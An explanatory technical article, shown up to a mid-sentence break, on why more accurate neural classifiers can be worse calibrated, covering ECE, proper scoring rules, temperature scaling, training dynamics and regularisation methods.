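# Accuracy and calibration in neural classifiers: why a more accurate model can be less reliable

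## What does accuracy leave out, and how is it measured?

A neural classifier is a neural network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "healthy" or "diseased" for a tissue scan. For each input it produces a label and a probability that the label is right, which researchers call the classifier's confidence. Accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier's quality, is the share of its labels that are right, regardless of confidence.

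Calibration is how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often predictions at that confidence are right. If a well-calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. A classifier that gets only 65 of them right is overconfident, and one that gets 95 right is underconfident. Accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse, because a change in training may fix some wrong predictions but push the confidences further from the actual rate of correct predictions. The more accurate model is then less reliable, where reliability means how safely people can act on the confidence. Reliability depends on calibration, both on average and in the worst case, and on how well the confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones.

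### From logits to a label

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ numbers, one per class, known as logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the $K$ results add up to 1. The model predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and its confidence is that value, $\hat p = \max_k p_k$.

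If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 changes the probabilities to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The first class has the highest probability both times, so the predicted label is the same, but the confidence rises from 0.665 to 0.867.

Accuracy over $n$ cases is

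$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(\hat y_i = y_i),$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted class, $y_i$ the true one, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when they match and 0 when they do not. No probability appears in the formula. An engineer could multiply every logit of a trained network by ten, which would drive most of its confidences close to 1, and the accuracy would not change by a single case.

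### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

In other words, among all predictions with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is right. Nobody can check this condition exactly, because confidence varies continuously and a finite test set rarely holds two predictions with the same confidence, let alone enough to measure a frequency. The usual solution is to sort the predictions into bins, such as all those with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9. Within each bin $B_m$, the share of predictions that are right, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, is then compared with their mean confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. The number of predictions in the bin is $|B_m|$.

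A reliability diagram groups predictions into bins by confidence and plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against the bin's mean confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues note, so a large gap may involve only a few predictions.

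Two summary numbers condense the diagram. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the share of cases in each of the $M$ bins, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|, \qquad \text{MCE} = \max_{m}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

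*Binary Classifier Calibration* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2014) introduced both measures, using ten bins. Its version is for yes/no problems and compares the stated probability of "yes" with how often "yes" is correct. The version above, for any number of classes, uses the confidence in the predicted class. Both measures depend on how the analyst draws the bins, so they can be misleading.

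A highly accurate classifier can still be poorly calibrated. *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015) describes a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that fits a boundary between two classes, trained on 1,000 simulated cases and tested on 1,000 more. It labelled 99% of the test cases correctly, yet its ECE was 0.14 and its MCE 0.35. Because it separated the two classes almost perfectly, well-calibrated probabilities would nearly all have been close to 0 or 1, so most of the error must have come from probabilities that were too close to 0.5.

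### Two models on 1,000 cases

A gain in accuracy can hide a loss in calibration. In a constructed example, two models label the same 1,000 cases, and each uses only two confidence levels.

| Model | Confidence | Cases | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0 |
| A | 0.70 | 500 | 350 | 0.70 | 0 |
| B | 0.99 | 800 | 696 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.72 | 200 | 144 | 0.72 | 0 |

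Model A is right on 450 + 350 = 800 cases, an accuracy of 80%. Its confidence matches its record at both levels, so its ECE and MCE are both 0. Model B is right on 696 + 144 = 840 cases, an accuracy of 84%. In its larger group, though, the confidence is 0.99 and the share right only 0.87. The gap of 0.12 is its MCE. Since that group holds 800 of the 1,000 cases, the ECE is

$$\text{ECE}_B = 0.8 \times 0.12 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.096.$$

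B is the better choice for anyone who needs only labels, since it makes 160 errors to A's 200. But 104 of B's errors, nearly two thirds, are among the 800 predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.99. If those predictions were well calibrated, only about 8 would be wrong. A also makes 50 errors at a confidence of 0.90, but that is as many as a user would expect at that confidence.

A model can have an ECE of 0 and still not be useful. If A gave all 1,000 cases a confidence of 0.80, it would still be right 80% of the time and its ECE would still be 0, but its users could no longer tell the group with 50 errors from the group with 150.

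### Scores that combine calibration and separation

Two older measures respond to both properties at once. Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{i,y_i}$$

Most classifiers are trained to minimise negative log-likelihood, which sums the negative logarithm of the probability given to each example's true class. With natural logarithms, a correct prediction made with probability 0.99 adds only 0.01 to the sum. A wrong prediction at 0.99 leaves at most 0.01 for the true class, so it adds at least 4.6, whereas a wrong one at 0.70 can add as little as 1.2. A few confident mistakes can therefore outweigh many correct answers.

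The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with $o_{ik}$ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - o_{ik})^2$$

The original Brier score ranges from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for forecasts that are certain and always wrong. For yes/no questions, many people score only the probability of "yes", which halves the range. A classifier's confidence can be scored the same way, as the probability that its label is right. By this measure, B does slightly better than A even though B is miscalibrated.

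Both measures are proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probabilities that the outcome really follows, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. The algebra is short for the yes/no Brier score. If an event has a true chance $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected penalty is

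$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. Not every plausible penalty has this property. Replace the squared difference with the plain distance between forecast and outcome, and let the true chance be 0.7. An honest forecast of 0.7 then has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a false claim of certainty has one of only 0.30. A modeller who trained or selected classifiers by that measure would be rewarding overconfidence.

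The right-hand side of the equation also shows how a proper score splits in two. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, prove that such a split exists for every strictly proper rule. For the yes/no Brier score, let $\nu(x)$ be the share of forecasts that state the probability $x$, and $\rho(x)$ how often the event follows them. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\sum_x \nu(x)\,(x - \rho(x))^2}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\sum_x \nu(x)\,\rho(x)\,(1-\rho(x))}_{\text{refinement error}}.$$

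Replacing each stated $x$ with the true frequency $\rho(x)$ removes the first term. The second remains because it comes from groups in which the event happens only some of the time. A user who learned to read model B's 0.99 as 0.87 would have calibrated confidences but still no way to tell which 104 of the 800 cases were errors.

ECE measures only the first kind of gap, so *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery*, a study of networks that predict the activity of chemical compounds, classes calibration errors as improper scores. A model can have an ECE of 0 even if it cannot separate cases, as the version of A with constant confidence does, so a low ECE means little without a second measure.

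### Temperature scaling

Recalibration is any adjustment of a trained model's probabilities, and engineers usually fit it on labelled data that they held back from training. The simplest method for a network with many classes is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$\hat q = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

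With $T = 1$ nothing changes. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, which approaches $1/K$ as $T$ grows and the probability spreads evenly over all $K$ classes. A temperature below 1 raises the confidence towards 1. In the three-class example, a temperature of 2 turns the logits 4, 2 and 0 back into 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.867 to 0.665. Guo and colleagues choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out data. Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order, so the predicted labels and the accuracy stay the same.

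### Who acts on confidence

Accuracy describes a whole test set, but many users of classifiers have to decide about one case at a time and need to know which predictions to trust. Guo and colleagues give two examples. A system that diagnoses disease should pass the patient to a human doctor when its network has low confidence. If a self-driving car's detection network cannot confidently tell whether an obstruction lies ahead, the car should rely more on its other sensors to decide whether to brake. Both safeguards work only if confidence drops when the network is likely to be wrong. An overconfident network, however accurate overall, can misdiagnose a patient with 99% confidence, and the system will not refer that patient to a doctor.

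Automatic approval has the same structure. Suppose an insurer pays a claim without review whenever a classifier labels it valid with a confidence of at least 0.95, expecting at most 5% of these payments to be mistakes. If the claims resembled the 1,000 cases above, model A would never reach the threshold, so staff would review every claim. With model B, the insurer would pay 800 claims without review, and 13% of those payments would be mistakes. Whether skipping review saves money depends on what errors and reviews cost, but the insurer cannot calculate this from the stated confidence.

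In other settings no single prediction matters much, and the probabilities feed a calculation. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it* (2021) gives the example of online advertising. A company forecasts clicks by adding up the predicted probabilities, and it may decline to show an advertisement whose expected revenue is below its cost. If the probabilities are twice as high as they should be, so is the forecast. The post adds that large systems chain several models together, and if each one is calibrated, a team can replace one without adjusting the parts that use its output. A team that swaps in a more accurate but overconfident classifier would have to adjust any part that uses a threshold such as 0.95, because a score of 0.95 would no longer mean a 95% chance of being correct.

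Medical researchers also worry that a model may lose its calibration when it is used at a new hospital. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images from several centres, reports ECE, MCE and Brier score for images held out from training, because doctors at another hospital would gain little from a screening tool whose probabilities were unreliable there.

### From weather forecasts to neural networks

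Most of these ideas come from meteorology. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a way to grade forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to announce something other than what they believed. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed the squared score now named after him, on which lower is better. He illustrated it with ten real forecasts of rain, which scored 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who knew that and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Brier also compared stated with observed frequencies in a longer series of 85 forecasts. Rain followed no more than half of the forecasts in any probability band, even the band from 80 to 100%, and he concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

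Forecasters later did much better. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed American forecasting programmes and found that forecasters could state such probabilities reliably. In 1982 the statistician Dawid wrote in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that people often considered calibration the minimum for a good forecaster. (He also calls it "reliability", a narrower use of the word than in this field's discussions of safe use.) He mentions a remedy, suggested by statisticians decades before temperature scaling, in which the listener reads a forecaster's 30% as 20% if it rains on only 20% of the days given that forecast.

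DeGroot and Fienberg then used refinement to choose between two well-calibrated forecasters. One forecaster is at least as refined as another if adding random noise to the first one's forecasts can reproduce the second one's. The least refined forecaster announces the long-run average every day, and the most refined says only 0% or 100% and is always right. Many pairs in between can't be ordered, because each forecaster may be better at picking out a different kind of day. A proper score ranks even these pairs, but the ranking can depend on which score is used.

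Machine learning researchers began studying calibration seriously in the 2000s, and the early results for neural networks were good. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared ten kinds of learning algorithm and found that neural networks were among the few that predicted well-calibrated probabilities without any correction. Support vector machines and boosted trees (which combine many small decision trees) gave probabilities that were too far from 0 and 1. Naive Bayes, which treats every input feature as independent evidence, gave probabilities that were too close to 0 and 1. The networks' reliability diagrams followed the diagonal on nearly all of the eight test problems, and recalibration could make their probabilities slightly worse.

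The experiments were small by later standards. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained every model on 4,000 cases, and all eight problems were yes/no questions with at most 200 input attributes. For the diagrams, they also chose the best-calibrated of the many networks they had trained on each problem. The result therefore shows that a small network could be well calibrated, but it is weaker evidence of how well calibrated a typical one was.

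Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues repeated the check on larger networks and harder problems. They trained a five-layer LeNet (a 1998 design) and a 110-layer ResNet (a 2016 design) on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet mislabelled fewer test images than the LeNet (27.8% against 44.9%), but its ECE was higher (16.5% against 4.9%), and its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

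## How can a network become more accurate while its probabilities get worse?

The ResNet's better labels and worse calibration can both come from the way engineers train classifiers. Accuracy is a poor target for training because a tiny change to a network's weights (its adjustable numbers) usually changes no label. Engineers therefore minimise log loss, typically by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss. Once a network labels all its training examples correctly, its training accuracy cannot rise, but its training log loss can still fall, and scaling up its logits will always lower it.

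### Larger logits, same labels

The margin of the predicted class over another class $j$ is the difference between their logits, $\Delta_j = z_{\hat y} - z_j$. *No Free Efficiency* (2026), a study of the side effects of cheaper training methods, expresses the softmax confidence through these margins:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \hat y} e^{-\Delta_j}}$$

Multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 widens every margin, which raises the confidence $\hat p$ without changing the predicted label. If that label is right, the example's log loss is $-\log \hat p$, which falls as the confidence rises. So if the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the logits lowers the loss on every example, however large the logits already are. The loss reaches zero only in the limit of infinite logits.

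Test data differ from training data because the network misclassifies some of the test examples. Suppose a network gives the three classes logits of 2, 1 and 0, in an order that depends on the example. It classifies all of its training examples and 80% of its test examples correctly. When it is wrong, the true class has the middle logit. The table shows what happens when the logits double, and then double again.

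| Logits | Confidence | Training log loss | Test log loss | Test accuracy | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.408 | 0.608 | 80% | 0.135 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 0.143 | 0.543 | 80% | 0.067 |
| 8, 4, 0 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.818 | 80% | 0.182 |

The training loss falls at both steps. The first doubling also helps on the test set, because the network was underconfident. The second makes it badly overconfident. The loss on each correct test prediction can then fall by at most 0.14, while the loss on each wrong one rises from 2.14 to 4.02. *No Free Efficiency* likewise notes that growing margins do not by themselves imply worse calibration, although they widen the gap in a bin that is already overconfident if its accuracy does not improve.

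### Why accuracy can still rise

Scaling alone leaves accuracy where it was. In real training, the weights also change direction, which moves the boundary between the classes. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out both changes for a linear classifier whose training classes a flat boundary can separate perfectly. They proved that after $t$ steps of gradient descent the weights are

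$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \text{a much smaller remainder},$$

where $\hat w$ defines the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The length of the weights grows like $\log t$, and the training loss shrinks like $1/t$. The direction settles far more slowly, with an error that for almost all datasets shrinks only like $1/\log t$. The boundary can therefore go on improving long after the last training error has gone. Meanwhile, every new example that the final boundary puts on the wrong side has a loss that grows in proportion to $\log t$.

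Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. Training ran for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data), and the table shows results on held-out validation images at three points in that run.

| | Epoch 50 | Epoch 400 | Epoch 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the last layer's weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
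| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Training log loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Validation log loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came while the network was still eliminating its last training errors. Between epochs 400 and 4,000 the validation error fell by only 0.2 percentage points, while the validation loss rose by half. The proof covers deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer, so the run illustrates the theory but does not follow from it.

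Soudry and colleagues advise engineers to decide when to stop training by watching the validation error rather than the validation loss, because the rising loss reflects larger weights rather than a worse classifier. This is sound advice for someone who needs only labels, but for someone who acts on the network's confidence, the network at epoch 4,000 may well be worse until its logits are rescaled.

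Guo and colleagues had seen the same divergence on CIFAR-100, in a 110-layer ResNet that skipped random layers during training. At epoch 250 they cut the step size tenfold, and both test error and test log loss dropped at once. Over the remaining epochs, the log loss got worse while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network's probabilities had overfitted but its predicted labels had not.

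A more direct test is to block the growth in confidence and see whether accuracy suffers. Hedges (2025), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, modified the gradient steps to do this. A simplified version of the method provably settles at points where the loss can be reduced further only by raising confidence, not by improving the boundary. On CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels, the method matched the accuracy of ordinary training with a lower test loss and less overconfidence, so the extra confidence did not improve accuracy, at least in that setting. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) looks for a related cause in the shape of the loss, tracking both ECE and how sharply the loss curves around the current weights throughout training.

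### Splitting a score into two errors

A worse log loss or Brier score does not reveal whether a model has become less well calibrated or less able to separate cases. The split into calibration error and refinement error does, and for the Brier score it takes only a few lines to derive. Take all predictions with the same confidence $x$, let $\rho$ be the share of them that are right, and let $o$ be 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Then

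$$(x - o)^2 = (x-\rho)^2 + 2(x-\rho)(\rho - o) + (\rho - o)^2.$$

The middle term averages to zero over the group, because the mean of $o$ is $\rho$. The last term averages to the variance of a yes/no outcome, $\rho(1-\rho)$. The group's average penalty is therefore $(x-\rho)^2 + \rho(1-\rho)$. Averaging this over all groups, weighted by each group's share of the cases, gives the calibration error plus the refinement error.

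Models A and B from the constructed example show the split at work. A's confidence matches its record in both groups, so its whole score is refinement error:

$$\text{Brier}_A = 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.150$$

B has a gap of 0.12 on 80% of its cases:

$$\text{Brier}_B = \underbrace{0.8 \times 0.12^2}_{0.0115} + \underbrace{0.8 \times 0.87 \times 0.13 + 0.2 \times 0.72 \times 0.28}_{0.131} = 0.142$$

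B is worse calibrated than A but has a better Brier score, because its better separation of right from wrong predictions outweighs its calibration error. Log loss, also computed on the confidence in the predicted label, ranks A above B.

| | Brier score | of which calibration | of which refinement | Log loss | of which calibration | of which refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.150 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.468 | 0 | 0.468 |
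| B | 0.142 | 0.0115 | 0.131 | 0.605 | 0.177 | 0.428 |

The two scores rank the models differently because of B's 104 errors at a confidence of 0.99, each of which is penalised by 4.6 in log loss but by less than 1 in the Brier score. How good B is now depends on how heavily its users want to penalise confident mistakes, but after perfect recalibration it would have the better result on both scores.

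Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, proved that, for every proper score, the best possible recalibration removes exactly the calibration error and leaves the refinement error. If $f$ is the model and $g$ any rule that replaces its stated probabilities with others, then

$$\text{refinement error} = \min_g \text{Risk}(g \circ f), \qquad \text{calibration error} = \text{Risk}(f) - \min_g \text{Risk}(g \circ f),$$

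where Risk is the expected score.

Accuracy, ECE and the Brier score therefore measure different things. Accuracy reflects only B's 40 extra correct labels, and ECE reflects only B's gap of 0.12. The Brier score depends on labels, calibration and separation together, so a perfectly calibrated model that separates cases less well than B could also score 0.142. The Brier score is also nearly the same for a wrong prediction at 0.99 confidence as for one at 0.9999, whereas the log loss is at least twice as high for the second.

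### Direction and length

In a simple model, Berta and colleagues traced refinement error and calibration error to separate properties of the weights. They assumed two equally common classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points with the same spread, and a linear classifier with weights $w$. Its error rate is $\Phi(-a/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $a$, which they call the expertise level, measures how well the direction of $w$ matches that of the best possible weights. The refinement error depends only on $a$. The calibration error also depends on the length of $w$, measured relative to the spread of the data, and is zero exactly when that length equals $a$.

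Training does not force $a$ and the length to be equal. A classifier with $a = 2$ and length 2 is calibrated and has an error rate of 15.9%. Suppose further training raises $a$ to 2.5 and the length to 5. The error rate falls to 10.6%, but the logits are now twice as large as they should be. When the classifier gives a class a probability of 0.98, the true chance is only 0.88. A temperature of 2 would remove all the calibration error in this model.

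Either calibration error or refinement error can start to rise first. Berta and colleagues studied logistic regression (a linear classifier with a softmax or its two-class equivalent) with a penalty on large weights, and calculated both errors as they relaxed the penalty. When most input features were about equally informative, calibration error nearly always reached its minimum first and then grew while refinement was still improving. They saw the same order in image classifiers. When only a few features were informative, refinement error often reached its minimum first.

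### Why the trade-off is not a law

In principle a classifier can have the best accuracy and perfect calibration together. A proper loss has its lowest expected value at the true probabilities, which are perfectly calibrated. A classifier that always picks the class with the highest true probability also makes as few errors as any classifier can. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, state a bound for logistic regression on yes/no problems:

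$$\text{error rate} - \text{lowest possible error rate} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\text{mean squared distance from the true probabilities}}$$

Probabilities close to the truth guarantee nearly the best labels, but a model can also choose the best labels with poor probabilities, because a label depends only on whether the probability is above or below one half. Any conflict between accuracy and good probabilities must come from whatever keeps the model from learning the true probabilities, such as a limited model, too little data or engineers' training choices.

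A model that cannot represent the true probabilities can be miscalibrated even with unlimited data. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two equally common classes, one spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1 the true chance of either class is one half, and outside that overlap the class is certain. Logistic regression puts the boundary at 0 and gets 75% of the labels right, the highest accuracy possible. But it can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve, so it is overconfident inside the overlap and underconfident outside it. A model that predicts one half everywhere would be perfectly calibrated but right only half the time.

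According to Błasiok and colleagues, a model that does not match the true probabilities is still guaranteed to be close to calibrated if no simple adjustment of its stated probabilities could lower its loss by much. They measure calibration without bins, using the smooth calibration error. This is the largest average that can be obtained by multiplying the model's errors (outcome minus stated probability) by a bounded, smoothly varying function of its stated probabilities. For the squared loss, the square of the smooth calibration error is at most the amount of loss that such an adjustment could remove.

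A deep network can usually make the adjustment itself with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues expect a well-trained network to have made it already. But the network makes the adjustment to reduce its training loss, while calibration on new cases depends on the test loss. The two losses are nearly equal for a model trained on a massive dataset, but they can differ widely for a model that has fitted every label in a small dataset. The proof concerns the condition on the loss, and extending it to real deep networks is an informed conjecture.

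### The calibration generalisation gap

If the difference between training and test data is what matters, it should be possible to measure it. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, start from a bound that holds for any two numbers:

$$\text{test ECE} \;\le\; \text{train ECE} + |\text{test ECE} - \text{train ECE}|$$

In experiments, ECE on the training data stayed close to zero throughout training, even while the network still made many training errors. The gap between test and training ECE was also no larger than the gap between test and training error. Together, these two regularities imply that test ECE is at most roughly the difference between test error and training error.

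This ceiling can rise while accuracy improves. Suppose a small network mislabels 30% of its training cases and 32% of its test cases, and a large one mislabels none of its training cases and 20% of its test cases. The large network is 12 points more accurate, but the ceiling on its ECE is 20 points instead of 2, though its actual ECE may be lower. Guo and colleagues' ResNet had a test error of 27.8% and an ECE of 16.5%, which is below the ceiling if its training error was close to zero.

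Carrell and colleagues trained a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on 10,000 synthetic images made to resemble CIFAR-10. Early on, its test error was above 20% but its test ECE was below 0.05. As it fitted the remaining training labels, its test error kept falling, but its test ECE rose until it was close to the test error. In theory, the test ECE of a network that trains forever approaches its test error, because its confidence goes to 1 on every case and the gap between confidence and accuracy becomes the error rate. When the researchers supplied fresh images instead of repeating the same ones, test ECE stayed low throughout.

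More data, or anything else that brings test error down towards training error, should therefore improve calibration as well as accuracy. Both regularities held across several designs, from older convolutional networks to transformers, though only on these synthetic images and without the distortions that engineers normally add in training. Carrell and colleagues say that neither regularity is universal.

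In *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, Futami and Nitanda (2025) have since proved a bound of the same form, showing that the smooth calibration error on new data is at most its value on the training data plus a generalisation gap. They also derive conditions under which two kinds of boosting (which builds a model from many simple ones) and two-layer networks are both accurate and well calibrated.

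### Overconfidence in simple models

A model can be overconfident without memorising its training labels. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) studies logistic regression under favourable conditions, where the data follow a logistic model and the number of examples $n$ is much larger than the number of features $d$. It proves that, as $n$ and $d$ grow in a fixed ratio, the fitted model is overconfident at every confidence level between 0.5 and 1, by an amount roughly proportional to $d/n$.

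The reason again involves length and direction. Let $w_\star$ be the true weights, $\hat w$ the learned ones and $\theta$ the angle between them. With normally distributed inputs, the true chance of "yes" when the model states the probability $p$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|w_\star\|}{\|\hat w\|}\cos\theta \cdot \sigma^{-1}(p) + \|w_\star\|\sin\theta \cdot Z\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns a logit into a probability and $Z$ is standard normal noise. If the learned weights equal the true ones, the expression reduces to $p$. Weights that are too long shrink the first term. Weights that point the wrong way shrink it too, and they also add noise, because the model has missed some of what determines the outcome. If both sets of weights have length 2 and the angle between them is 30 degrees, a stated 0.90 corresponds to a true chance of about 0.83. The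 weights are not too long here, so the overconfidence comes entirely from estimating the direction imperfectly.

In simulations with 100 features and 400 to 10,000 examples, Bai and colleagues found overconfidence at every sample size, and more of it with fewer examples. Logistic regression on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs from five classes was also overconfident. But when Bai and colleagues replaced $\sigma$ with a specially built curve, the model became underconfident, though only for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

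Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, used the same angle between the learned and true weights to correct the probabilities. Their method mixes noise into the logit and averages over that noise, using more of it when the angle is larger. They proved that the corrected probabilities are calibrated when the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion, and that no other function of the same logit comes closer to the true probabilities.

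Wu and colleagues examined the opposite case, where labels are noisy and there are at least as many features as examples, so the model can fit every training label. If gradient descent continues forever, the expected log loss on new cases grows without limit and the predicted probabilities stay a fixed distance from the true ones. If it stops at the right time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. In the proof, however, the right time depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice.

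In their simulation with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, training past that point worsened both the predicted labels and the probabilities, whereas Soudry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had gained accuracy from very long training. A likely reason for the difference is noise in the training labels. Most CIFAR-10 photographs have one clear label, so fitting the last few can still improve the decision boundary, but fitting partly random labels shifts the boundary to match chance patterns in the training set.

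## Which training choices raise accuracy and worsen calibration?

Besides training for longer, engineers raise a classifier's accuracy by enlarging the network, changing its training data or loss, and averaging several networks. The best evidence on whether any of these choices harms calibration comes from controlled experiments that vary one choice and hold the others fixed.

### Size, batch normalisation and weight decay

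Guo and colleagues ran an early set of such experiments in 2017. On CIFAR-100, they varied the depth of a ResNet, then fixed the depth at 14 layers and varied the width (the number of pattern detectors in each layer). Larger networks tended to make fewer errors, but their ECE was substantially higher. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated. Guo and colleagues attributed the higher ECE to larger networks fitting their training labels more easily, after which their confidence keeps growing.

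Batch normalisation speeds up training by keeping the signals inside a network within a similar range. When Guo and colleagues added it to a six-layer convolutional network, accuracy improved slightly but calibration got worse, whether the training steps were large or small.

Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every training step. Guo and colleagues trained 110-layer ResNets with different amounts of it, and both too little and too much hurt accuracy. ECE kept falling as weight decay increased well past the amount that gave the best accuracy, apart from a small rise at the very end of the range. An engineer who tunes weight decay for accuracy alone will choose too little of it for calibration. This fits the same explanation, since smaller weights mean smaller logits.

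Batch normalisation seemed to make weight decay less necessary. The best 2015 models on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, used about a tenth as much weight decay as their predecessors. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown what causes miscalibration, and they drew each of these curves for a single type of network on a single dataset.

### Mixup and label smoothing

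The main danger in those experiments was overconfidence. Two other popular ways of raising accuracy lower the network's confidence, because they train it on labels that are less than certain.

Label smoothing moves a share $\alpha$ of the target probability from the true class to the others. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the target for the true class is 0.9 instead of 1. Log loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the targets, so scaling up the logits without limit no longer reduces the loss. But a network that gives every prediction a probability of 0.9 and gets 97% right is underconfident by 0.07.

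Mixup blends pairs of training images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Here $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. An image that is 70% cat and 30% ship has the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 ship". If all values of $\lambda$ are equally likely, the larger share averages 0.75, so the network rarely trains on a label that gives one class a probability of 1 unless both images belong to the same class. The test images, however, are unmixed photographs. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020) describes mixup as a compromise between more varied training data, which reduces overfitting, and a mismatch with the test data, which can harm calibration.

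The compromise often helps a single overconfident network. *h-calibration* (2025), a study of recalibration, lists several experiments in which mixup or label smoothing improved calibration. When Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, adding mixup raised accuracy from 63.7% to 66.5% and cut ECE from 20.7% to 7.0%.

Label smoothing can also overcorrect a model's overconfidence. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) applied label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.05$ to a ResNet on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The error rate fell from 49.8% to 47.1%, and ECE barely changed, from 15.3% to 15.2%. But the temperature that gave the best calibration fell from 1.4 to 0.7. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, so label smoothing had replaced overconfidence with about as much underconfidence.

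### Why averaging lowers confidence

A deep ensemble is a set of copies of a network, each trained from different random starting weights, whose predicted probabilities are averaged. The copies make partly different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for estimating a network's uncertainty.

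Averaging can lower confidence but never raise it above the members' mean. If member $m$ of an ensemble of $M$ networks gives class $k$ the probability $p_k^{(m)}$, then

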